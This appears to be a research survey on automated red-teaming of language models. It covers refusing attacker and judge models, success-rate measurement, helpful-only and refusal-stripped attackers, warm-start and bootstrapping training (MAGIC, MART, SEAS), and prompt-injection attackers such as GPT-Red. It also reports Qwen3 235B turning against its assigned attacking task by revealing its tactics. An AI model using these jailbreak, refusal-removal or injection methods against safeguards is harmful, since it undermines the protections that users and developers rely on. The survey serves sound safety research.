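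Qwen3 235B frequently misread its task as preventing a jailbreak and steered the conversation to safe topics. It got responses with the highest harm grade on 12.9% of the goals, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1. However, Hagendorff and colleagues attribute the low rate largely to its habit of telling the target what tactics it was using. They used all four models as released, so single-turn attack training can't be the only cause of drift.

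### Judges that refuse

A judge model usually has safety training too, and it has to read the most harmful material in the test. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a judge that refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer said. The judge's provider returned each refusal as a normal response rather than an error, so the software dropped those two questions and averaged the other four. Menezes and colleagues had to correct eight earlier reports. Six questions are too few to show how common this is, but the missing scores are unlikely to be random, since a safety-trained judge can be expected to refuse the most harmful material most often.

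Counting unscored responses as safe multiplies the measured success rate by another factor, 1 − q, where q is the share of successful attacks that the judge declines to score. If the tester drops those responses instead, the rate covers only the responses the judge scored.

Judges that do return a score can still be wrong in ways that differ between targets. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

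$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. In their example, two targets each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It misses more successes on one target and raises more false alarms on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

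Safety training could bias these errors in either direction. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that a safety-trained judge may score harmful replies too low. Franco had five models from different companies judge the same 6,840 apparent successes, and the share they confirmed ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 66.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. The spread might reflect safety training or different standards of harm, and the study can't separate the two. Franco also read a small sample of confirmed successes against one target and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal or a defensive or educational framing, then gave the harmful content. A judge that gives too much weight to the opening would label these replies safe.

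Automated judges can also overstate attack success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight of them to the same 520 responses from a Llama-3 model and got success rates between 1.9% and 7.7%, while a human annotator found 5.0%. The highest rate came from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flagged 34 responses that the annotator had not counted. Of these, 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, and the classifier had flagged them because of their subject.

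*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that repeated sampling makes false alarms worse. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, then with ten independent attempts per goal it would record at least one success on 18% of goals, even against a target that never fails.

### What to report

For each category of harm, a report should give the number of attempts, attacker refusals, unparseable outputs, prompts sent and successes. Every attempt is either a refusal, an unparseable output or a prompt sent, so those three counts should add up to the number of attempts. Readers can then calculate the success rate per attempt, which measures how this attacker performs against this target, and the rate per prompt sent, which is more informative about the target. The report should separately count responses that the judge would not score. Someone also has to read a sample of the sent prompts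 to check that they haven't drifted from the goal.

Refusals and unparseable outputs need separate counts because they have different remedies. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, count them separately for judges, and the same practice would suit attackers. Telling them apart takes some care. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), the software logged some overloaded-server errors as refusals, and it would have classed a refusal in ordinary prose, without the expected label, as an unknown phase of the attack. Researchers can correct such mistakes later if they keep the raw text of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the logs from earlier studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

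Some testers rerun refused attempts. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models carry out the stages of a penetration test, does this and reports 6 refusals in 648 runs of the two stages that write and revise exploits. Reruns hardly affect the result when the refusal rate is under 1%, but at 85% they would fill most of the data set with whatever prompts the attacker eventually wrote without refusing.

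## Which model should serve as the attacker?

When an attacker model refuses 85% of the time, the obvious remedy is to use a different one. However, some alternatives write weak attacks, and others are available only inside the companies that made them.

| Starting model | Capability | Instruction-following | Access | Added risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model without assistant training | Varies with size | Poor | Open for many models | Low until someone trains it to attack |
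| Chat model with little safety training | Usually low, because most are old | Fair | Open | Low, since anyone can download it |
| Developer's helpful-only model | Close to the current product's | Good | The developer and those it admits | High if it leaks |
| Open model after removal of its refusals | Close to the original's | Good, with occasional refusals | Open, after further training | Moderate, since others could make their own |
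| Safety-trained model as released | Up to the best available | Good when it doesn't refuse | Anyone who can use the model | Low, since it is already in use |

A pretrained model does not tend to refuse, so its main drawback is the work of prompting or training it for each kind of failure. It is unclear how it would compare with an assistant of the same size, because all 22 attackers that Panfilov and colleagues compared were assistants.

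Vicuna-13b and Mixtral-8x7b, the chat models that earlier studies chose for their light safety training, both date from 2023. A tester who insists on a chat model that never learned to refuse will usually end up with an old one.

A helpful-only model avoids that trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a helpful-only version, produced during training, that "does not include any safeguards". Such a model is the most convenient attacker for a developer because it is as new as the product and has no refusals to work around. Outsiders rarely get access to one. Anthropic lets external evaluators examine versions without harmlessness training, but to test those versions, not to use them as attackers against other models.

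Outsiders can get something similar by undoing the safety training of an open model. Panfilov and colleagues did this to every attacker before comparing them, using a method meant to preserve general ability. They measured each attacker's ability after the change, so its score would reflect any loss. The modified model may still refuse sometimes, as Owiredu-Ashley's did. It will also answer harmful questions from anyone who can access it.

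### Safety-trained models as they are

Using a safety-trained model as released takes the least work, and it succeeds more often than the refusal rates reported for GPT-4 suggest. Hagendorff and colleagues gave four reasoning models only written instructions for the attack. DeepSeek-R1 was effective, and so were Grok 3 Mini, which obtained an answer with the highest harm grade on 61 of the 70 goals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did so on 50. When the researchers sent the same requests directly to the targets, even the most compliant target gave such an answer on only three.

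Those counts somewhat overstate the attackers' success, because one success against any of the nine targets was enough. Across all four attackers' conversations, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-graded answer on only two of the 70 goals. Still, three of the four attackers took on an openly adversarial role and were good at it. Rahman and colleagues found the opposite with most of the instruction-tuned models they tried, so a tester has to try the specific model with the instructions it will be given.

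The *GPT-Red* paper has a comparable result for prompt injection. With only a prompt and a single attempt, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red-teamers on scenarios from a public competition. It did considerably better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, it matched the specially trained GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones. The paper identifies this baseline only as GPT-5.5, so it is unclear whether it had the public version's safety training.

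Further training can also start from such a model. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), reinforcement learning improved an instruction-tuned model's attacks, even for kinds of goals it hadn't been trained on.

For a team outside a large developer, it makes sense to try a strong released model first and count how often it refuses. If it rarely refuses, removing the refusals gains little and creates a model that the team has to guard.

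### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues measured what a tester loses by using an attacker weaker than its target. They tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attackers with 29 targets, including over 150 against closed reasoning models. Each attacker worked through the first 50 requests in HarmBench, using published attack methods in which it revises its prompts based on the target's replies. They counted a request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and scored each pair by its most successful method.

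They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, as the measure of capability. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score. For a given target, what mattered was the gap between the two models, defined as

$$\delta = \log\frac{m_a}{1-m_a} - \log\frac{m_t}{1-m_t}$$

where m_a and m_t are the attacker's and the target's scores as fractions. The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a line for each target that relates the gap to the success rate p:

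$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = k\,\delta + b$$

The median line across targets, which leaves out the Llama 2 models and Llama3-8b because they fitted poorly, has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. For an attacker that scores 60%, the median line gives these success rates:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Gap δ | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.81 | 65% |
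| 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 90% | −1.79 | 2% |

An older attacker that scores 30% would succeed on only about 1% of requests against the target that scores 80%. A tester who chose the older model because it complies will see no refusals from it and a low success rate, and may overestimate how well the target would resist a newer attacker. If the tester keeps the same attacker for several years, each new target will tend to look safer than the last, partly because the attacker is falling behind.

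Panfilov and colleagues apply the same reasoning to human testers. They give them a fixed score of 89.8% and predict that they will succeed less often as models improve, but acknowledge that people learn from one attack to the next in ways these methods don't capture. They also advise developers to retest deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out, since adversaries can use it as an attacker.

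The curve is a rough guide. Four early Llama models resisted attack far better than their scores predicted, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. Newer models may have had better safety training as well as more capability, and the study can't fully separate the two. The median line predicts a success rate of about 0.1% at gaps below −3.5, but Panfilov and colleagues report only that the observed rates there did not exceed 20%.

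A more serious limitation of Panfilov and colleagues' study is that its attackers had no training in red-teaming. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker from a four-billion-parameter assistant, and it succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra in nearly half of its test cases. Those attacks were prompt injections rather than requests for harmful content, so the two studies' success rates aren't comparable, but the result shows that a small model can become a useful attacker of a much larger one. Panfilov and colleagues accept that their trend might not hold for attackers trained this way, and add that attackers trained on one target often do poorly against newer ones. A team that trains a small attacker may therefore have to retrain it for each new target.

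A team that can use only one strong model should make it the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues kept two attackers fixed and changed the model that graded their prompts during the attack. Stronger judges were better at picking the most promising prompt, but success over all 25 attempts hardly changed. Across attackers, success correlated more strongly with scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro than with scores on science and mathematics. This may mean that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge, although models that do well on one part of the test generally do well on the rest.

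### What developers and institutes use

OpenAI used a helpful-only model as the attacker in the smaller controlled experiments for *GPT-Red*, but started the full training run from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. That run used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. The team also mixed in ordinary training tasks to keep the attacker honest and following instructions, evidently because they thought training it only to attack could damage those abilities.

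Starting with a strong model is consistent with the capability-gap results, but OpenAI's experiments don't show how much of GPT-Red's success came from GPT-5.5 and how much came from the training. The comparison on data-theft tasks suggests that GPT-5.5 could already handle the easy cases and that training mattered for the hard ones.

Anthropic has used Claude to test Claude. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces a passage from the Claude 4 system card about pilot agents built from Claude and trained to imitate a human evaluator. An agent sends messages that appear to the target to come from a person, and it can also write the target's standing instructions. Anthropic used the same auditing agent in its 2025 assessment of OpenAI's models.

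*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a later version with 2,300 sessions for each model tested, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model conducts the sessions, and a separate model scores the target on around 30 aspects of its behaviour, including honesty. Much of this work doesn't involve asking for anything harmful, so a safety-trained investigator should have less reason to refuse than an attacker that has to write jailbreaks.

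Kellogg asked how anyone could know that the auditors weren't compromised. Even an uncompromised attacker may share its target's blind spots if both come from the same model family, and so never try the attacks that would expose them. OpenAI takes a similar risk when it uses an attacker based on GPT-5.5 to test GPT-5.6. Adding an attacker from another developer would be a sensible check, even if that attacker is weaker.

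Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has disclosed more about its methods than about its models. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), its red team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a system that had refused a dangerous request, and the system eventually complied. In February 2026 UK AISI announced "boundary point jailbreaking", an automated technique for generating jailbreaks against heavily defended systems. Neither description makes clear what part, if any, an attacker model plays in writing the prompts.

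### Who should hold the attacker?

According to its announcement of *GPT-Red*, OpenAI keeps the attacker separate from the models it deploys so that adversaries can't get the attacker's skills. In OpenAI's copy of the prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked a working AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

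Because GPT-Red is private, outside researchers can't rerun the comparison with human testers, and other companies can't use it to find weaknesses in their own agents.

The usual argument for openness is that secrecy protects little when adversaries can get an equivalent. *Red-Teaming & Evaluation*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that releasing any model that users can fine-tune amounts to releasing an equally capable version without safeguards. If so, publishing a copy of an open model with its refusals removed saves adversaries some effort but gives them no new capability.

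This argument is much weaker for GPT-Red. Its advantage over GPT-5.5 came from a training run that few organisations could afford, and removing a model's refusals doesn't reproduce that advantage. The case for withholding an attacker therefore depends mostly on how much skill its training added. Owiredu-Ashley's release of a trained attacker is harder to justify by that standard.

Researchers can share their methods without sharing a trained attacker. Panfilov and colleagues published their code and documentation. Anthropic released an open-source replication of its evaluation agent, and materials for its other agents, with *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Other teams can repeat these methods with a model they already have, though they may get weaker results.

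Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to act as jailbreak agents. That would hinder casual misuse of the most capable closed models, but honest testers would also get more refusals and depend more on whoever controls a compliant model.

One compromise is to let vetted outsiders use a less restricted model without giving them a copy. Anthropic already does this for some purposes. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to approved people and organisations. A similar arrangement for attacker models would let the developer log use and withdraw access.

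Such controls work only if someone enforces them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors had used Anthropic's models without the usual biological filters. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors screened inadequately. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. The contractors weren't using attacker models, but a red-teaming programme that relies on outside staff could fail in the same way.

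Teams that don't want to keep their own attacker model can use a service. *GreyZone* (2026) lists several, including Promptfoo, PyRIT and Dreadnode, which generate attacks and run them against a customer's agent. But a service may have access to only part of what the agent does, so it can miss a successful attack. Customers should ask how often the service's attacker model refused to write an attack.

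## What does a supervised warm start teach?

A team that picks a safety-trained assistant as its attacker can use supervised fine-tuning to teach it the job before reinforcement learning begins. With z for an attack goal, x for its example prompt and π for the attacker, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,x)}\big[\log \pi(x \mid z)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,x)}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi(x_t \mid z, x_{<t})\Big]$$

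This loss is the negative log-probability of the example prompt given the goal, averaged over the examples. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the second form, which has one term for each token given the tokens before it. The loss is low when the attacker is likely to write the example prompts.

### What the loss changes

Call an output usable if it accepts the task, follows the format and pursues the goal. Every example is usable, so the probability of writing a particular example is the probability of writing something usable, multiplied by the probability of choosing that text from all the usable ones. The loss therefore splits into two terms:

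$$-\log \pi(x \mid z) = -\log P(\text{usable} \mid z) \;-\; \log \pi(x \mid \text{usable}, z)$$

Suppose 5% of the attacker's outputs for the exercise goal are usable before the warm start and 90% afterwards. The first term then falls from −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00 nats to −ln 0.90 ≈ 0.11 nats, where a nat is the unit of log-probability in natural logarithms.

The second term is usually much larger. If the example prompt has 60 tokens and a loss of 1.5 nats per token, the total loss is 90 nats, and the rise in usable output accounts for about 3% of it. The training loss therefore barely reflects the improvement that matters most to a tester. To find out whether the warm start worked, the tester has to sample outputs and count the usable ones.

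The attacker probably learns to accept the role and to follow the format from the same few tokens. In many of these systems, the example outputs open with a marker that introduces the attacker's private reasoning, whereas a refusal opens with a word like "I". As in refusal training, fine-tuning updates the model most strongly on tokens it had considered improbable, so much of the early effect should be to make that marker more likely. Once the attacker has opened its reasoning as the examples do, it should go on to attempt the task, because it tends to continue text consistently. None of the papers on warm starts tests this explanation.

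The target should see only the final prompt, so the attacker's private reasoning has to stay separate from it. An attacker with the exercise goal might reason that a summary of train times leaves room for a closing tip, then write the sentence that asks for one. If the software can't tell where the reasoning ends, it may send the reasoning to the target or discard the attempt. In Feng and colleagues' system, one unparseable message ends the conversation.

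Some output formats are hard enough to justify a warm start even if the model doesn't refuse. Wang and colleagues' attacker constructs entire tasks for an AI agent, including the user's request, the tool definitions and the results the tools return. They added a supervised phase because the untrained attacker, Qwen3-8B, could not reliably produce valid tasks. They did not give refusal as the reason, so a helpful-only model might need the same preparation.

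The loss also penalises an attacker for ignoring its goal. If the examples were spread evenly over 440 goals, an attacker that wrote good prompts but ignored the goal would give each example 1/440 of the probability it would give if it used the goal. That would add ln 440, or about 6.1 nats, to the loss on each example. An assistant already uses its instructions, so it will avoid most of this penalty before any warm-start training.

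An attacker trained on single-message examples may still drift in long conversations, as Owiredu-Ashley suggested. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a simulated malicious user, built from a model that might otherwise break character or refuse. Its supervised training examples are whole conversations in which the user steers towards a stated goal. The simulated user gets no reinforcement learning afterwards.

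The attacker also learns which tactics exist, but it doesn't learn which ones work unless the examples favour them. Feng and colleagues designed their warm start to teach the format and all the tactics without favouring any. Reinforcement learning then finds the tactics that work on a particular target.

### The first phase of MAGIC

Wen and colleagues started from SorryBench, a public collection of 440 plain harmful requests and 8,800 rewritten ones. Each plain request has 20 rewritten versions: six in different writing styles (such as slang), five using forms of persuasion, four in codes or ciphers, and five in other languages. The attacker learns to produce a rewritten version when given the plain request.

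The input doesn't indicate which of the 20 strategies to use, so the attacker does best by giving each one a probability of 5%. This gives a loss of ln 20, or about 3 nats, however long it trains. An attacker that always chose slang would give the other 19 strategies almost no probability and have a high loss on the 95% of examples that use them. The supervised loss therefore discourages the attacker from settling on a single strategy, whereas reinforcement learning tends to make it do so.

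SorryBench contains each request before and after rewriting, but not the reasoning that led from one to the other. Wen and colleagues gave both versions to a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, and had it write a first-person account of how someone might have rewritten the request. These accounts are reconstructions, since the rewritten request already existed. The trained attacker writes its reasoning before the prompt, so the reasoning can influence the prompt. Guo and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on examples of such reasoning produced noticeably more effective attacks when it reasoned before writing the prompt.

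For the last part of the data, another model, Qwen2.5-Max, rewrote 20,000 harmless requests to look like attacks while still asking for nothing harmful. For instance, it might place a question about exercise inside an elaborate role-play. These examples prepare the attacker for the later game against the defender, in which half the requests are harmless and the defender loses reward for refusing them. They make up 69% of the rewritten requests, so the attacker spends most of its warm start learning to make harmless requests look like attacks.

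Wen and colleagues ran the game with and without this phase to test its value, but they scored the resulting defenders, not the attackers.

| Defender | Attacker's starting point | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Assistant as released | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After the warm start | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |
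| Llama-3.1-8B | Assistant without refusals | 4.1% | 84.0% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | After the warm start | 28.1% | 95.6% | 96.4% |

Before this training, disguised harmful requests succeeded against the Qwen model 70.1% of the time, so both of its defenders improved greatly. The defender trained with the warm start was easier to attack than the other but refused fewer harmless requests. Wen and colleagues explain that a warm-started attacker writes stronger versions of both harmful and harmless requests, so the defender can't do well by refusing everything.

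That is plausible, but the 20,000 harmless examples might account for most of the effect, because they taught the attacker to produce the kind of request that the first defender wrongly refused. A run with only the harmful examples would have shown whether better attacks mattered too. The Llama result is also less certain than the Qwen one, because the paper reports 14.7% for the warm-started version in its main results but 28.1% in the ablation.

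Elsewhere in the paper, the assistant as released succeeded as an attacker on 37.3% of harmful questions against Qwen2.5-7B, and the fully trained attacker succeeded on 58.0%. The trained attacker had been through both the warm start and reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Wen and colleagues write that the attacker's exploration is "highly sensitive" to its supervised start. They set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing kept the attacker close to its warm-started version, and the supervised phase could affect later training only through the starting point it provided. One of their examples suggests how that starting point matters. During reinforcement learning, the attacker wrote a request that combined role-play with translation into French. Wen and colleagues present the combination as new, but the warm-start data contained both parts.

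### A warm start built from weak attacks

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warm-starts an attacker that writes prompt injections. The attacker trains against a fixed, undefended agent, and its successful attacks become training data for a defended agent.

To make each training example, He and colleagues took a task that the agent shouldn't carry out and applied one of six existing styles of injection to it. They then asked the undefended model to explain briefly how the style had turned the task into the injection. The attacker learned to write the explanation first, then the injection. As in MAGIC, the explanation was written for an attack that already existed, but it was shorter and came from an ordinary small assistant rather than the much stronger model that Wen and colleagues used.

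Explanations of this kind may be easier to obtain than attacks. For a separate attack in their tests, He and colleagues drafted injections with a model that does not refuse, because a safety-trained model refused and returned nothing. They mention no such trouble with the explanations, but they give no refusal rate for either task.

They also chose weak examples on purpose. In a pilot against the undefended agent, the six styles in the warm start succeeded 6.2% to 17.4% of the time, while the five styles they kept back for testing succeeded 25.2% to 46.2% of the time. An attacker that imitated its examples perfectly would therefore still perform poorly, so the warm start leaves nearly all the improvement to reinforcement learning.

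An ablation on the defended agent suggests that this was enough. The five held-out attack styles succeeded 26.0% of the time when the agent trained only on fixed attacks, and 4.2% when it trained on those the attacker had discovered after its warm start. An adaptive attack that revises its injections after each attempt succeeded 50.0% and 17.5% of the time, respectively. The discovered attacks were clearly more useful for defence, but He and colleagues didn't run the attacker without its warm start, so it is unknown whether reinforcement learning would have found the same attacks anyway.

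Keeping the test styles out of the warm start makes the evaluation more credible. If the attacker had learned them from examples, it would have exposed the defended agent to them before the test, and the test would partly have measured the agent's memory of them. Owiredu-Ashley's experiment may not have kept the test styles out of the warm start.

The held-out styles may still have entered the defender's training data, though. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning settled on two styles of injection, both among the five that He and colleagues later held out. Leaving a style out of the warm start doesn't stop the attacker from rediscovering it. A stricter test would search the discovered attacks for the held-out styles and remove any matches before training the defender.

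### Choosing the examples

People can write the examples. This may be worth the cost where variety matters, because the paid adversaries in the 2022 study repeated themselves less than the supervised attacker did.

Most recent warm starts rely on a stronger model for at least part of the data. Wen and colleagues took harmful rewrites from a public collection and used a stronger model only for the reasoning. Wang and colleagues also used one for the attacks. Their model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, turned about 10,000 ordinary agent tasks into adversarial ones and explained how it had constructed each one. The set also included about 10,000 harmless examples.

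A stronger model can write longer and more elaborate prompts than the attacker could, but its examples also reflect its own habits and refusals. For example, if it refuses to write prompts about malicious code, the attacker will see few of them and may continue to refuse or perform poorly in that category. Counting the stronger model's refusals by category before training would show where examples are missing.

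The model in training can also rewrite examples in its own words. To prepare their defended agent, He and colleagues collected runs in which an injection had succeeded, had the undefended model rewrite each as a safe run, and fine-tuned the same model on about 2,000 of the results. This method is appealing for training an attacker because text in the model's own style already has a high probability. Training then changes the probabilities of most tokens only slightly and concentrates on the new parts, such as the markers and the acceptance of the task. But the examples can be no more inventive than the model that rewrote them. Training on the attacker's own successful prompts has a similar limit.

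The number of examples ranges from about 2,000 for Guo and colleagues to nearly 29,000 rewritten requests for MAGIC, and none of these papers compares different amounts. The total can also be misleading. MAGIC's 8,800 harmful rewrites come from only 440 requests. With one strategy per request, the same number of rewrites could have covered 8,800 requests, which would have taught the attacker much more about goals but much less about strategies.

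He and colleagues offer some evidence, from training a defender, that variety matters more than volume. Before designing their method, they fine-tuned an agent on fixed attacks plus those from the attacker that had settled on two styles. The attack success rate for one held-out style rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, but the average over all five held-out styles fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. Part of that fall may come from the two styles that the attacker had rediscovered, since the agent had now seen them in training.

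A large natural dataset can still be unbalanced. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* also trains a monitor, which watches a conversation and chooses how to intervene. Some interventions were rare in simulated conversations, so the training data came from random sampling, which gave each type similar exposure. The same method can balance an attacker's warm-start data when some strategies or categories of harm are rare.

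### When to stop

Wen and colleagues give no rule for ending the supervised phase, so a tester has to judge from general reasoning when to stop. In the invented example, raising usable output from 5% to 90% reduced the loss by 2.89 nats. Raising it from 90% to 99% would reduce the loss by only another 0.10. By then, almost all the remaining loss comes from the wording of the examples, and further training mainly teaches the attacker to copy them. Training for a single pass, as Perez and colleagues did, guards against this copying.

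Stopping the warm start slightly too early is probably safer than stopping it too late. Reinforcement learning can correct occasional format errors if it includes a format reward, as MAGIC does. He and colleagues also include one, with a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a successful attack and 0.3 for variety. An attacker that has memorised its examples is harder to fix, because it rarely samples anything else for reinforcement learning to reward.

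A practical rule is to set aside some goals, sample several prompts for each at regular intervals during training, and stop when the share of usable prompts levels off. The tester should also track how much the prompts repeat one another. If repetition rises while the usable share stays flat, training has gone on too long.

### Does it weaken other refusals?

A warm start teaches an attacker model to accept harmful requests when they are framed as red-teaming tasks. It might then also answer harmful questions that users ask directly. Wen and colleagues tested refusals extensively, but only in the defender, which has separate weights. Work by He and colleagues likewise tested the defended agent, so neither paper shows whether the attacker still refused harmful questions asked directly.

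Panfilov and colleagues found safety training easy to undo in open models, which suggests that training on thousands of examples of compliance would have some effect beyond the red-teaming task. But the examples all share the same instructions and format, so the attacker may learn to comply only when it sees them. Owiredu-Ashley's fine-tuned attacker still refused occasionally even within its task, so some of its safety training had survived.

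A simple experiment would be to ask the attacker a set of harmful questions directly, without the red-teaming instructions, before and after the warm start. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on harmless rewriting, would show how much of any change came from fine-tuning in general. Until someone reports such a result, a developer should assume that a warm-started attacker has weaker refusals and restrict access to it. The question is more pressing for systems such as Self-RedTeam, which Wen and colleagues use for comparison, because a single model plays both attacker and defender. Any damage to its refusals would also affect the model that the developer wants to make safer.

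## How can an attacker learn from its own successes?

A warm start relies on examples that people or another model wrote, but an attacker that succeeds even occasionally can supply its own. In this method, called bootstrapping, the tester samples many prompts from the attacker, sends them to the target, and fine-tunes the attacker on the ones that the judge marks as successes. The new attacker then writes the next batch. Perez and colleagues did one round of this when they trained their supervised attacker on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies.

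Suppose that in round n the attacker writes prompt x for goal z with probability π_n(x|z), and that x succeeds with probability s(x). If fine-tuning makes the attacker match the kept prompts exactly, then

$$\pi_{n+1}(x \mid z) = \frac{\pi_n(x \mid z)\, s(x)}{\sum_{x'} \pi_n(x' \mid z)\, s(x')}$$

Each round multiplies the probability of a prompt x by its success rate s(x), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Over n rounds, the multiplier is s(x)ⁿ. The exact solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same form if the reward is log s(x) and the penalty weight β is 1/n. Adding a round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty, which lets the attacker move further from its starting model.

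A refusal never succeeds, so in this ideal case refusals disappear after one round, even for the attacker in the earlier example, which refused 85% of the time and succeeded in 6% of its attempts. But if the attacker always refuses a particular goal, none of its attempts at that goal pass the filter, and it can improve on that goal only if what it learns from other goals carries over.

### Where the first successes come from

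Collecting 2,000 successes takes about 33,000 prompts at a success rate of 6% and two million at 0.1%, so it helps to start from material that raises the initial rate. People can write the first prompts, or the tester can take them from an existing dataset. Using a dataset takes less work, but a target whose developer trained on the same dataset will probably resist those prompts better.

A model can also draft candidates from a written policy that describes a class of unwanted responses. For example, the policy might forbid lifestyle advice that the user didn't ask for. The attacker could then draft prompts about exercise, sleep and diet even if no one had listed those goals, and the filter would pick out the prompts that elicit such advice.

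### MART

Meta's *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the loop, began with about 2,400 prompts that people had written to provoke unsafe answers, and used about 1,700 of them for training. Each prompt was labelled by topic and style. The attacker and the target both started as the pretrained model LLaMA-65B, fine-tuned on general instructions with the harmful ones removed. Neither had much safety training, so attacker refusal was unlikely to be a problem.

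The attacker first learned to take a human-written prompt and write another on the same topic in the same style. In each round, it then wrote variations on the previous round's successes. The target answered them, and a reward model, trained to predict human ratings, scored each answer for safety. Variations that drew unsafe answers became the attacker's new training examples. The target trained on its own answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

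The table shows the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, according to the reward model.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human-written test | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The fall from 31.4% to 4.8% is the paper's headline 84.7% reduction. Human raters found a smaller reduction of about 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The reward model behind the first figures had also selected the target's training data, so the target may have learned to produce responses that this model scores well. That may not fully explain the gap, because the reward model's rates for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came from another company, were also only about half the human rates. It may miss the subtler failures of safer models. In either case, the human figure is the one to quote.

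The attacker kept up with the target for two rounds and then fell behind. Once only about 10% of its prompts worked, Ge and colleagues struggled to collect enough training data for another round, and they suggest bringing in human testers or other attack methods at that point. They also tried an attacker that saw successful examples in its prompt but never trained on them. It had the lowest success rate of all the methods they compared, but it had also skipped the initial training on human prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeatedly training on successes.

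### SEAS

Filtering discards the failed prompts, which are usually most of the data. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the failures as well as the successes. Its dataset had about 18,000 prompts, most of them from crowdworkers, covering five categories of risk and nine styles of attack. The attacker and the target both started from the pretrained Llama-3-8B. The attacker learned from the dataset to read a few prompts of one type and write a new one of the same type.

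For each round, Diao and colleagues made 5,000 new inputs, each from three prompts of the same type drawn at random from the dataset. The attacker wrote five prompts for each input, and the target answered each prompt five times, which gave 125,000 responses. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled the responses. This produced about 4,800 pairs, each with a successful prompt x⁺ and an unsuccessful prompt x⁻ for the same input z.

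The attacker trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(x^{+}\mid z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^{+}\mid z)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(x^{-}\mid z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^{-}\mid z)}\right)\right]$$

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and the reference model is the previous round's attacker. At the start of a round both ratios equal 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the attacker comes to favour the success over the failure. Only the gap between the two matters, so the loss can fall even while the successful prompt becomes less likely, provided that the failed one drops further. Supervised fine-tuning always pushes the successful prompt up.

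The target trained in the same way on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Diao and colleagues then ran every attacker against every target:

| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
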